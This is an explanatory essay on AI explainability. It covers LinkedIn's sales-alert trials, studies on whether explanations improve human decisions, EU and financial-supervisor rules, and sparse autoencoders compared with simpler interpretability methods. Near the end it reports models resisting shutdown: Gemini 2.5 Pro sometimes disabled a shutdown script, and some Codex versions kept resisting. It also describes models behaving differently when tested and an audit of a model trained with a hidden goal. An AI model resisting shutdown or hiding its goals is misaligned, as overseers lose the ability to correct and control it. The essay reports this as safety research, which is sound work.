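
LinkedIn sells recruitment and advertising products to companies, and uses models to predict which customers will buy more and which will leave. Its data scientists built CrystalCandle, first called Intellige, to explain these predictions to sales staff. *CrystalCandle* (Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad, 2021) describes how the tool works.

The software first computes attributions with a method such as LIME or SHAP. A salesperson would struggle to understand the result, because the inputs have names like "job_view_s4". Data scientists therefore group related inputs by hand and write a sentence template for each kind of group. The software fills in the customer's figures to produce sentences such as "Views per job changed from 200 to 300 (+50%) in the last month." It ranks each sentence by the most important input in its group, removes sentences that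 largely repeat one another and shows the top few.

By the end of 2020, more than 5,000 sales representatives, who looked after over three million customer accounts, had access to these explanations. This is routine, large-scale use that no law required. Early readers couldn't tell whether "distinct countries of job posts" referred to the people viewing the advertisements or the people the employer wanted to hire, so the data scientists held sessions with sales staff to reword the explanations.

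Yang and colleagues measured how often staff clicked on alerts. In one part of the business, staff clicked on 5.9% of the new alerts and 2.4% of older ones that relied on simple rules. But the new alerts also came from better models, which could account for some of the difference.

In a randomised trial that followed, sales staff received alerts for only some of their accounts. For job advertisements, 17.0% of sales opportunities succeeded with the alerts and 14.0% without. Average spending per account was $65,733 with the alerts and $32,626 without. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, nor were the results for a second product.

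*Unlocking Sales Growth* (Jena, Yang and Tan, 2023) reports a larger trial of a later system that also used CrystalCandle. For six months, each salesperson saw scores and explanations for a random half of their accounts and neither for the other half. Among staff who opened the tool at least once, renewals relative to target were 8.08% higher for the accounts with scores and explanations. Each group had about 4,500 accounts.

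The 8.08% may overstate the benefit to the company. Each salesperson had accounts in both groups and a limited number of hours. If salespeople paid more attention to the customers with scores, they may have called the others less, which would widen the gap between the groups without raising total sales by the same amount. Jena and colleagues randomised accounts instead of people so that no employee would lose income by not having the scores. This was sensible, but it makes the effect hard to rule out.

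Both trials also compared providing scores and explanations with providing neither. LinkedIn would have needed a third group of accounts, with scores but no explanations, to measure what the explanations added. The evidence that the explanations helped comes mostly from what staff told the company. In a focus group, some said they needed to know the reasons for a score before acting on it. Others said the explanations led them to contact customers they might otherwise have overlooked, which would be consequential use.

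Staff also liked having important facts about a customer in one place, so some of the benefit may have come from those facts rather than from understanding the model. A simpler baseline would show each salesperson the biggest recent changes in an account, without calculating attributions.

### Explanations compared with the prediction alone

The most useful evidence on what explanations add comes from experiments in which everyone sees the AI's prediction but only some people also see an explanation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses several datasets of this kind, covering 16 types of explained advice and 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. In the one dataset with expert dermatologists, explanations did not improve on the AI's advice alone.

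The researchers were mainly interested in a different way of combining people and AI, in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person decides when they disagree. This was more accurate than AI advice with explanations in 11 of the 16 comparisons, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. The first person can't over-rely on the AI's answer because they never see it, but some cases need two people.

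Earlier results look more favourable to explanations, partly because some studies compared people who had AI predictions and explanations with people who had no AI help. Any improvement in those studies may have come from the predictions. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites several studies in which explanations seemed to improve accuracy, including some that made this comparison. In one of the cited experiments, on predicting people's incomes, explanations that listed important inputs also tended to increase over-reliance on the AI when it was wrong.

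Language models can now write fluent reasons for almost any answer, which makes persuasion a bigger concern. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* compares showing people an AI's predictions alone with adding neutral explanations or either of two kinds designed to persuade. Of the 80 people who saw only predictions, 24 were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with both persuasive kinds. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it showed no sign that more persuasive explanations improve decisions.

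### Where checking is cheap

Judging by the exceptions, an explanation seems to help most when it points to something the user can check with much less effort than redoing the whole task. In the British credit experiment, participants could compare the debt record with the applicant's profile in seconds, and a mismatch between the two was the only error that any of the fuller explanations helped them catch. To spot the other errors, they had to know what a sound lending decision looks like, and the explanation encouraged them to adopt the algorithm's assessment instead.

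*Explanations are a Means to an End* gives some support to this account. In its reanalysis of an experiment on detecting deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. The researchers also calculated how much explanations could help an ideal user, and found that most of the potential benefit came from drawing attention to information already in the case. A reader can judge a suspicious phrase directly, without trusting the model's reasons for picking it out.

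Some users can check a model's output more easily than others. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* cites an experiment on predicting reoffending in which explanations of each input's contribution worked better for people who knew something about the subject. A salesperson who reads that a customer's job advertisements are getting more views can look up the figure or call the customer, and loses only a few minutes if the prediction is wrong. A doctor who sees a heat map over a lung may have to read the whole X-ray again to decide whether the model was right.

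Some explanations help clinicians catch only one kind of error. If imaging software draws a box around a suspected bleed, a radiologist can quickly look inside it and reject a false alarm. But when the software draws no box, the radiologist can find a missed bleed only by reading the whole scan.

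## What European law and financial supervisors require

Some laws require an explanation whether or not it helps people decide. In the European Union these are mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act, a 2024 law that sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. Banks and insurers also answer to supervisors, who issue guidance on controlling the models these firms use.

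It is often assumed that rules like these push organisations to adopt interpretability tools. Most of them can be met without one.

| Rule | Who explains what to whom | When | Is an interpretability tool necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation behind a fully automated decision explains its logic to the person affected | On request | Not for a readable model, but usually some method for a complex one |
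| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider of a high-risk system tells the organisations that use it how to interpret the output | When it supplies the system, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, written instructions can be enough |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using a high-risk system explains the system's role and the main elements of a decision to the person affected | On request, from a disputed date | Only if staff don't otherwise know the reasons |
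| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers document their models for the firms that build on them | When they supply the model | No |
| US guidance on model risk (2026) | Banks check that their own models are sound | Usually before first use, then during use | No, it is one option among several |

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on the person's explicit consent. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only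 a general description of the system.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the argument in favour of a right to an individual explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The duty to explain fell on the scoring company. This is consistent with *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), which treated a credit score as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

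Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. The information it sent her also showed a very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal over €10 a month. A Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
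- the mathematical formula for the score;
- the value the company had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's score, so that she could check the explanation.

This list looks like a description of a scorecard. If Dun & Bradstreet used one, its staff could have read CK's result from a table without any interpretability tool, and the obstacle was secrecy, as it was with COMPAS.

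The Court held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, so the formula on the expert's list would not have been enough by itself. But a company can't refuse to explain a system because it is complex.

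The Court added that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed with the GDPR in mind eight years earlier. A clerk could work one out for a scorecard by subtraction, but for a gradient-boosting model with hundreds of inputs, somebody has to run the model on altered versions of the applicant's data until the result changes. That search is a simple interpretability method. Shapley values would be a less direct way to comply, because they show which inputs lowered a score but not how much those inputs would have to change.

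The company must describe what it "actually applied", which in effect requires a faithful explanation, but the person receiving the explanation can rarely test it. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to verify that the decision was based on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not require this in its answer. CK can check her personal data under another part of Article 15, and Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the profile it sent her and the one used in the refusal. Checking the explanation itself is mostly a job for an authority or a court.

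A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or expose other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person who asked for the explanation may see. The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

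According to the Court, the right exists mainly to let people contest a decision. The way companies comply might work against that purpose. In the British lending experiment, participants who learned which inputs mattered most became less likely to challenge bad decisions that rested on accurate data.

### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act uses "provider" for a company that develops an AI system or puts its name on one, and "deployer" for an organisation that uses it. Under Article 13, providers must design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, as well as any technical features that help to explain its output. A provider whose system has no such features can probably still comply by explaining in writing what the output means, how reliable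 it is and when to disregard it.

When a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, Article 86 of the Act gives the people affected a right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Under the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the decision must significantly affect the person, and they must consider its effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. The right covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* names employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields on that list, and the trade body Leaseurope notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

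The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that are only partly automated, such as when a loan officer reads a score and then decides. It applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. The European consumer federation BEUC concludes in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 doesn't apply wherever the GDPR's right to an explanation does. Because the GDPR's right concerns fully automated decisions, Article 86 will mainly be used for decisions in which a person takes part.

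This also makes it easier to comply without an interpretability tool. Suppose a bank writes that an AI score contributed to a refusal, that an employee also reviewed the applicant's bank statements, and that the main reasons were high debt and irregular income. The bank can take the reasons from the employee's notes if the employee weighed this evidence, but if they only followed the score, the bank needs some way to find out what lowered it.

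BEUC argues that an explanation should also help consumers recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data, poor validation or a lack of human oversight. An attribution for one decision would reveal little about these, which are matters for documentation and audits. BEUC has asked for official guidelines and warns that without them the right to an explanation could become "a purely formal obligation".

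#### What the postponement does to Article 86

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date that Austria's social affairs ministry gave in a consumer manual (Sozialministerium, 2025). In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

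Article 13 is in Section 2 of that chapter, so the amendment postpones it. The amendment does not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte warns in *Digital Omnibus AI* that anyone who assumes all deadlines have been extended may overlook duties that still apply.

Read literally, Article 86 has therefore applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so nobody can yet demand an explanation. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have named Article 86 in the postponement if they had wanted to delay it. Both readings are reasonable, and the amended text doesn't expressly rule out either.

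Under the literal reading, a bank that buys its model might have to give applicants an explanation 16 months before its supplier has to provide the information required by Article 13.

Many existing systems may be exempt anyway. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use on the new date only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that introduces a credit model in early 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design might never have to give an Article 86 explanation for it, although the GDPR would still cover fully automated refusals. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

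#### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chat assistants, and a code of practice sets out how developers can meet them. The code's first chapter covers transparency and includes a documentation form, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025). A developer can complete such a form without running an interpretability tool. A bank that reads the form learns about the model in general, but not why the model gave a particular answer.

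### What financial supervisors expect

*Managing explanations* comes from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. It reviews guidance on model risk, the danger of losses or bad decisions from faulty or misused models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that only a few national authorities had such guidance. They examined six documents from five countries, and only a couple of the documents mentioned explainability.

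Financial supervisors mostly expect explainability indirectly. Firms have to document a model's theory, assumptions and limitations. Staff who did not develop the model must check that it is conceptually sound. Under the American guidance of 2011, managers who used a model were also supposed to be able to question its assumptions when the output made no sense. These requirements are hard to meet if nobody understands the model. The guidelines also require closer scrutiny of riskier models, and complexity counts towards the risk. Explainability therefore becomes more relevant for the models that lack it, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call somewhat ironic.

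The guidance for insurers comes closest to requiring a particular tool. In 2025 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggested that insurers could require tools such as Shapley values or LIME whenever they use a complex system. Insurers could instead restrict themselves to simple systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. If they can't achieve the desired level of explanation, they should consider other measures, such as better data management and human oversight, and document them.

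Authorities disagree most about models that firms buy. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a supplier's model as unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. Japan's regulator accepts that firms may have to validate bought models with the best information available. The Emirati rule, if applied strictly, would exclude many commercial language models, since a bank can't know how the developer trained them. The Japanese approach is closer to what British firms reported in 2026, when most relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

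Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't think supervisors should require full explanations in every case. They point out that post-hoc explanations can be unfaithful, can change drastically when the input changes slightly, and have no accepted test of correctness. They suggest that supervisors could allow a complex model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it clearly performs better than simpler ones. In return, the firm would test the model's stability often, strengthen human oversight and install "circuit breakers" that stop the model automatically in extreme conditions. If a model helps to set a bank's minimum capital, supervisors could restrict it to certain types of exposure or set a stricter floor under its results.

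None of these safeguards explains an output. If supervisors adopted the proposal, firms would have less legal reason to use interpretability tools on the models that are hardest to understand.

Supervisors also need people who can judge the explanations firms submit, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call training them "no trivial task". A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025) reports that the Bank for International Settlements, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and Britain's FCA are building their own prototype tools to make model decisions easier to follow.

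#### American guidance since April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the US federal bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk, which had been in place since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that examining a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. A bank can therefore keep Shapley plots in its validation file, or compare the model with a simpler one and keep those results instead.

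The guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents, and banks should choose suitable controls for these under their general risk management.

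The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's model risk handbook for bank examiners. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the handbook's 2021 edition as an example of guidance that explicitly addresses explainability. That edition required a decision on whether a model that was hard to evaluate was explainable enough for its use, and told examiners to check whether banks considered explainability when they rated a model's risk. The regulators plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In the meantime, American supervisors are putting less pressure on banks to explain their models than they were in 2025. The change does not affect the separate duty to give refused applicants reasons, because that duty comes from a statute.

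### Does the law drive adoption?

American consumer lending is the best evidence that a legal requirement can bring interpretability tools into use. Lenders must give reasons for every refusal, and several companies now sell tools that help lenders with complex models do this. The rule suits these tools because the principal reasons for a low score are very nearly what an attribution method calculates.

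The GDPR puts much less pressure on companies to automate explanations than American law does. Under the GDPR, people have to ask for an explanation, and the Court of Justice left companies considerable freedom in what to write. A company that receives a few dozen requests a year can have an analyst answer each one by hand, but a lender that refuses thousands of applications a week has to automate the notices American law requires.

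In Britain, 81% of financial firms using AI had an explainability method in 2024, although they had no American notice rule to comply with. They do have to answer to data protection law and to supervisors. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority treats a lack of explainability as one source of a model's complexity, and complexity counts towards the model's risk. But most of the firms' explanations were probably also easy to produce, since gradient-boosting models were the most common type and Tree SHAP runs quickly on them. The survey can't separate the effect of the law from that of convenient software. To do so, researchers would have to compare lenders that use the same type of model under different laws, or follow the same lenders before and after a rule changes.

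Routine use can also arise without a legal duty, as it did with LinkedIn's explanations for its sales staff. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, only 8.8% of respondents named compliance as a goal, although few of them worked in industry.

A legal duty can reduce the use of interpretability tools. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an industry survey in which explainability was the top AI issue that financial firms raised with their supervisors. A firm with this concern may buy an attribution package, but it may instead keep its scorecard or have an employee make the final decision. The European Banking Authority has asked banks to avoid unnecessary complexity, and a bank that does so will have fewer black-box models to explain. If the law is meant to let people understand decisions, a readable model may serve that purpose better than wide use of interpretability tools.

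### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

*Post-hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) examines "adversarial" situations, in which the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposing interests. A lender explaining a refusal, unlike an engineer debugging a model, may prefer that nobody finds the model's faults. According to a summary by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the paper argues that post-hoc methods are ambiguous, open to manipulation and unable to supply a single true reason for a decision.

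The ambiguity alone could let a lender hide a reason for refusing a loan. In the earlier example, the main reason for the refusal changed from debt to payment history when the reference population changed. If the two candidates were instead the applicant's postcode and a late payment, a lender worried about a discrimination claim would have a motive to choose the reference population that put the late payment first. Every number behind the refusal letter would be correct, and the applicant could not discover that a different reference population would have put the postcode first.

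Counterfactual explanations leave a similar choice about what to disclose. An applicant might have passed if they had been five years older, or if they had earned £3,000 more. Both statements can be true, but only the first shows the applicant that their age counted against them.

A company can also manipulate a black-box model so that its explanations mislead people. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) on how to do this.

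This argument is a serious objection to relying on post-hoc explanations as evidence in a dispute, but rules can limit the problem. The CFPB's commentary already narrows the comparison groups that American lenders may use. An authority could also require a company to choose its method and reference population before it receives any complaint, and to keep the version of the model that made the decision. An investigator could then run other methods on the same case and check whether they produced different reasons. The Court of Justice has made part of this possible by requiring companies to show disputed trade secrets to an authority or court, but the authority would still need staff who know what to look for.

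A glass-box model leaves less freedom in explaining a decision, because everyone can see each factor's weight. Someone still has to choose a comparison group, but an applicant's adviser who has the table of weights can repeat the calculation with a different group.

### Enforcement

The Dun & Bradstreet case shows how slowly a right to an explanation can work. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give CK meaningful information, and the company challenged the order in court. On 23 October 2019 a federal court found that the company had broken the GDPR. That decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, concluded that the company had already done enough, although it had provided no further information since the ruling. CK then went to court to have the decision enforced. The Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025,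 more than five years after the federal court had ruled in her favour, and the case then returned to Vienna.

American regulators have looked more closely at whether explanations are accurate, as in the CFPB's examinations of car-loan companies and the Massachusetts settlement with Earnest. In both cases, they came closer to requiring evidence that explanations are faithful to the model, though they did not name a particular tool.

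It is less clear what will happen to a company that ignores Article 86. BEUC describes a complaint to a national market surveillance authority as the natural next step. But the AI Act sets no EU-wide maximum fine for breaching Article 86, so the penalty for an ordinary lender will depend on national law.

The Digital Omnibus gives the European Commission's AI Office stronger powers over the systems it supervises directly, which include those built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer. According to the text from the Council of the EU, the office can order a company to provide "access to, and explanations relating to," such a system, appoint outside experts, and impose fines for breaking any applicable part of the Act. A company might answer such an order with documents and interviews. But if the office or its experts chose to examine activations, the results could become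 public, because the office must publish the main content of its non-compliance decisions and the names of the parties.

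## How sparse autoencoders compare with simpler methods

An authority that obtained a language model's activations would still have to work out what they meant. Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open-weight model from Google, produces 3,584 unlabelled numbers at each layer for every token (a word or part of a word). From 2023 onwards, many researchers hoped to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to interpret these numbers. In tests since 2025, simpler methods have mostly done better when the user already knew what to look for.

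### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron, one of the small computing units in a network, often seems to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction, a particular pattern across many activations, and these directions overlap. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate them.

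Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, worked with published SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. An SAE of this kind works in five steps:

1. The language model processes a text, and the researcher records its activations at one layer.
2. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, combines the 3,584 activations for a token into a score for each of about 131,000 features.
3. The SAE sets every score below a learned threshold to zero. In the sparsest versions, only about ten features stay active per token.
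4. The second half, the decoder, has a fixed direction for each feature, which is a list of 3,584 numbers. It multiplies the direction of each active feature by that feature's score and adds up the results.
5. The total is a reconstruction of the original activations. During training, an algorithm adjusts the SAE's weights to make the reconstruction closer while keeping few features active.

In symbols, where *x* is the list of activations, *z* the feature scores and *x̂* the reconstruction:

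z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

*W* and *b* are learned weights, and σ sets low scores to zero. The first part of the loss is the squared difference between the original activations and the reconstruction. The second part is the number of active features multiplied by λ, a penalty the researcher chooses.

If λ is 0.1, an SAE with a squared error of 4.0 and 10 active features has a loss of 5.0, while one with an error of 2.5 and 30 active features has a loss of 5.5, so the first looks better. If the researcher sets λ to 0.05 instead, the losses become 4.5 and 4.0, and the second looks better.

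Neither loss depends on whether a person can name the features or use them. The loss is also averaged over a large body of text, so an SAE can miss a rare concept with almost no increase in loss, even if that concept is the one an auditor most needs. Jørgensen and Hansen expect this kind of training to favour frequent topics. They also cite a 2026 finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, so a low loss does not identify a single correct list of features.

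An SAE can also steer a model. The researcher sets the score of one feature, *f*, to a chosen value α, runs the decoder, and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything except the chosen feature cancels out, which leaves:

new activations = x + (α − z_f) d_f

Here *d_f* is the feature's direction. The result is ordinary steering along that direction, with a strength that depends on how active the feature already was. The SAE contributes the direction, so to outperform a simpler method it has to find better directions.

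### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model to bring the concept into its answers. The tests covered two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the published labels of SAE features.

The methods that needed training got 144 short examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. A language model wrote the texts that contained the concept at less than $0.00006 each, so the examples for one concept cost less than a cent. The detection test also included texts that used a related word in a different sense, such as "bank" in the financial sense when the concept was a river bank.

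Wu and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, another name for the AUC in the FinRegLab study of credit models. Guessing would score 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a model that writes about the Golden Gate Bridge instead of answering the question scores zero.

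The table gives averages over the four layers. Difference in means is the usual way to make a steering vector. LoRA and LoReFT are fine-tuning methods that train few parameters. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented, learns one direction for both tasks.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
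| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Prompting steered the models much better than the SAEs did. Its average score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAEs scored about 0.16 on both.

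The detection results are more favourable to SAEs. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the best feature, instead of relying on the labels, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAE often contained a suitable feature, but the published label was attached to a different one. They accept that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' weak performance. But anyone who has labelled examples can also subtract two averages, which takes much less work and scored 0.942.

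Counting words detected concepts almost as well as the best SAE feature. The vocabulary of the artificial texts probably made their concepts easy to identify, so this test may not show much about detecting concepts that depend on context. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but the second worst at steering, because a direction that separates two sets of texts need not be one that the model uses when it writes.

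### A partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the published labels with better ones. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people ask questions and tag them with topics such as "baseball". They labeled a feature with a tag if the feature was active on much of the text in posts with that tag and seldom active in other posts. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features whose direction barely affected the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

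They then ran AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench and far better than the original SAE results, but still worse than prompting.

The comparison is uneven because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the features that best matched common, simple topics, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled from the whole list of labels. Prompting also scored higher on Jørgensen and Hansen's topics, which suggests that they were easier, and the LoRA score came from Wu and colleagues' topics. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features and the old labels, they got results much like those in AxBench. But easier topics can't explain all of the improvement, because the SAE features nearly matched prompting on the same topics when rated for including the concept.

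Jørgensen and Hansen also write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, while they chose one for each feature. According to Wu and colleagues, AxBench also used a strength chosen separately for each concept. If so, this difference can't explain the higher scores.

SAE features with automatic labels are therefore usually poor for steering, but carefully selected ones can be decent. Selecting them requires labelled data, which removes much of the reason for using an SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model, which makes it less useful in production, and they see more value in it for research.

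Prompting has an advantage over steering with SAE features because developers train models to follow instructions. A company that wants its chatbot to talk about baseball can simply ask it to. Steering matters more for jobs that prompting can't do well, such as stopping a model from noticing that it is being tested. But when Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, SAE features worked no better than ordinary steering vectors.

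### SAEs as classifiers

A tool that is useless for steering can still be a good detector. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) looked for situations in which SAEs ought to help a probe. They took 113 classification datasets and made the task harder by using few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. In these conditions, a probe limited to a few meaningful SAE features should be less likely to learn from noise than one that uses all the activations.

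Probes on SAE features performed best on some datasets. But a practitioner has to choose a method before seeing the test results, and with enough datasets any reasonable method will perform best on a few. So the researchers also compared a toolkit of ordinary methods with the same toolkit plus SAE probes, and found that adding the probes brought no consistent improvement. SAEs could also expose mislabelled data and spurious cues, but the researchers found simpler methods that did this about as well.

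Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, reported similar results in 2025. In a test of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, ordinary linear probes did better than SAE probes on types of prompt missing from the training data. The team had expected a probe built from a few readable SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better. One likely reason for the result is that an SAE loses some of the information in the activations, which a probe that reads them directly can still use.

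SAEs also did poorly at removing unwanted knowledge from models, and the team cut back its work on them. In one comparison, however, SAE-based classifiers were better at finding personal information in text, but worse when all the text was in English. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2024 result in which SAEs offered the best available trade-off between stopping a model from writing regular expressions (compact search patterns) in code and preserving its other abilities.

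### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Because nobody has to choose a concept before training an SAE, it can turn up something that nobody would have put on the list.

Researchers used SAEs on Gemma models, for instance, to study how a model handles names. They found some features that were active for people and films the model could correctly state facts about, and others for those it could not. Although the search did not involve refusals, strengthening an "unknown" feature made a chat model refuse questions it could normally answer. Strengthening a "known" feature caused it to give made-up facts about people it had no information about. The features thus pointed to part of the mechanism that determines whether a model answers, and strengthening them confirmed this.

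In 2025, Anthropic tested discovery more directly by training a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenging four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, using SAEs among other techniques. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed. The result doesn't isolate the value of SAEs, because the successful teams also had the data. Some of the training documents discussed the goal openly, so the SAEs may have served partly as an elaborate way to search for suspicious text.

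A researcher still has to recognise an interesting feature among the thousands that an SAE produces. They then know which examples to collect, so they can use the simpler methods. SAEs may therefore be most useful at the start of an investigation, and a team that drops them halfway through has not necessarily wasted its effort.

### Google DeepMind's change of approach

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It would instead work on specific problems in making advanced AI safe, using whatever method solved them.

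The team's experience with SAEs was an important reason. For months it had judged its SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but it was out of reach, and although the error shrank, nobody could tell what a somewhat smaller error meant for what an SAE could do. The team found that it had learned far more from the tests on practical tasks, and doubted that it could have decided to cut back on SAE work without them.

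The newest AI models also showed behaviour that researchers had previously discussed mostly in theory, such as acting differently in tests, so there was more to study directly. The most useful results in interpretability had come from partial understanding, and near-complete understanding still seemed far away.

The team now recommends that researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for the real goal. If the goal is to catch a future model that hides its intentions, a proxy might be to extract a secret from a current model trained to keep it. A proxy is worth using only if success on it would persuade the researchers that they were closer to the goal. A proxy can also test understanding. For example, a researcher might predict the effect of changing one part of a network and then check the prediction.

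The other main recommendation is to try easy methods first, and the team gives an example from its own work on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving maths problems on a computer due to shut down before the work was finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. They read the model's written reasoning and saw that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

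This did not require looking at the model's activations. The same clarification did not always work on other companies' models. The research group Palisade found that some versions of OpenAI's Codex still occasionally resisted.

### Arguments over the new approach

Some critics in AI safety think that choosing only projects with a foreseeable benefit discourages the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their work on mechanics and evolution, so they might never have started if they had chosen projects this way.

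Orgad and colleagues describe how researchers in 2021 came to see certain layers of a language model as a memory that stores information under keys. That work recommended no particular application, but later researchers used the idea to edit individual facts in models. Orgad and colleagues also trace representation fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoReFT, to interpretability findings. Interpretability research therefore helped produce one of the methods that beat SAEs in AxBench, where LoReFT also beat LoRA.

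The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to continue with it, though its members disagree about how large that part should be. But they think researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. The team advises setting a time limit, often two weeks, and then checking whether the work has led to a testable prediction. Researchers may continue after that, but should do so deliberately.

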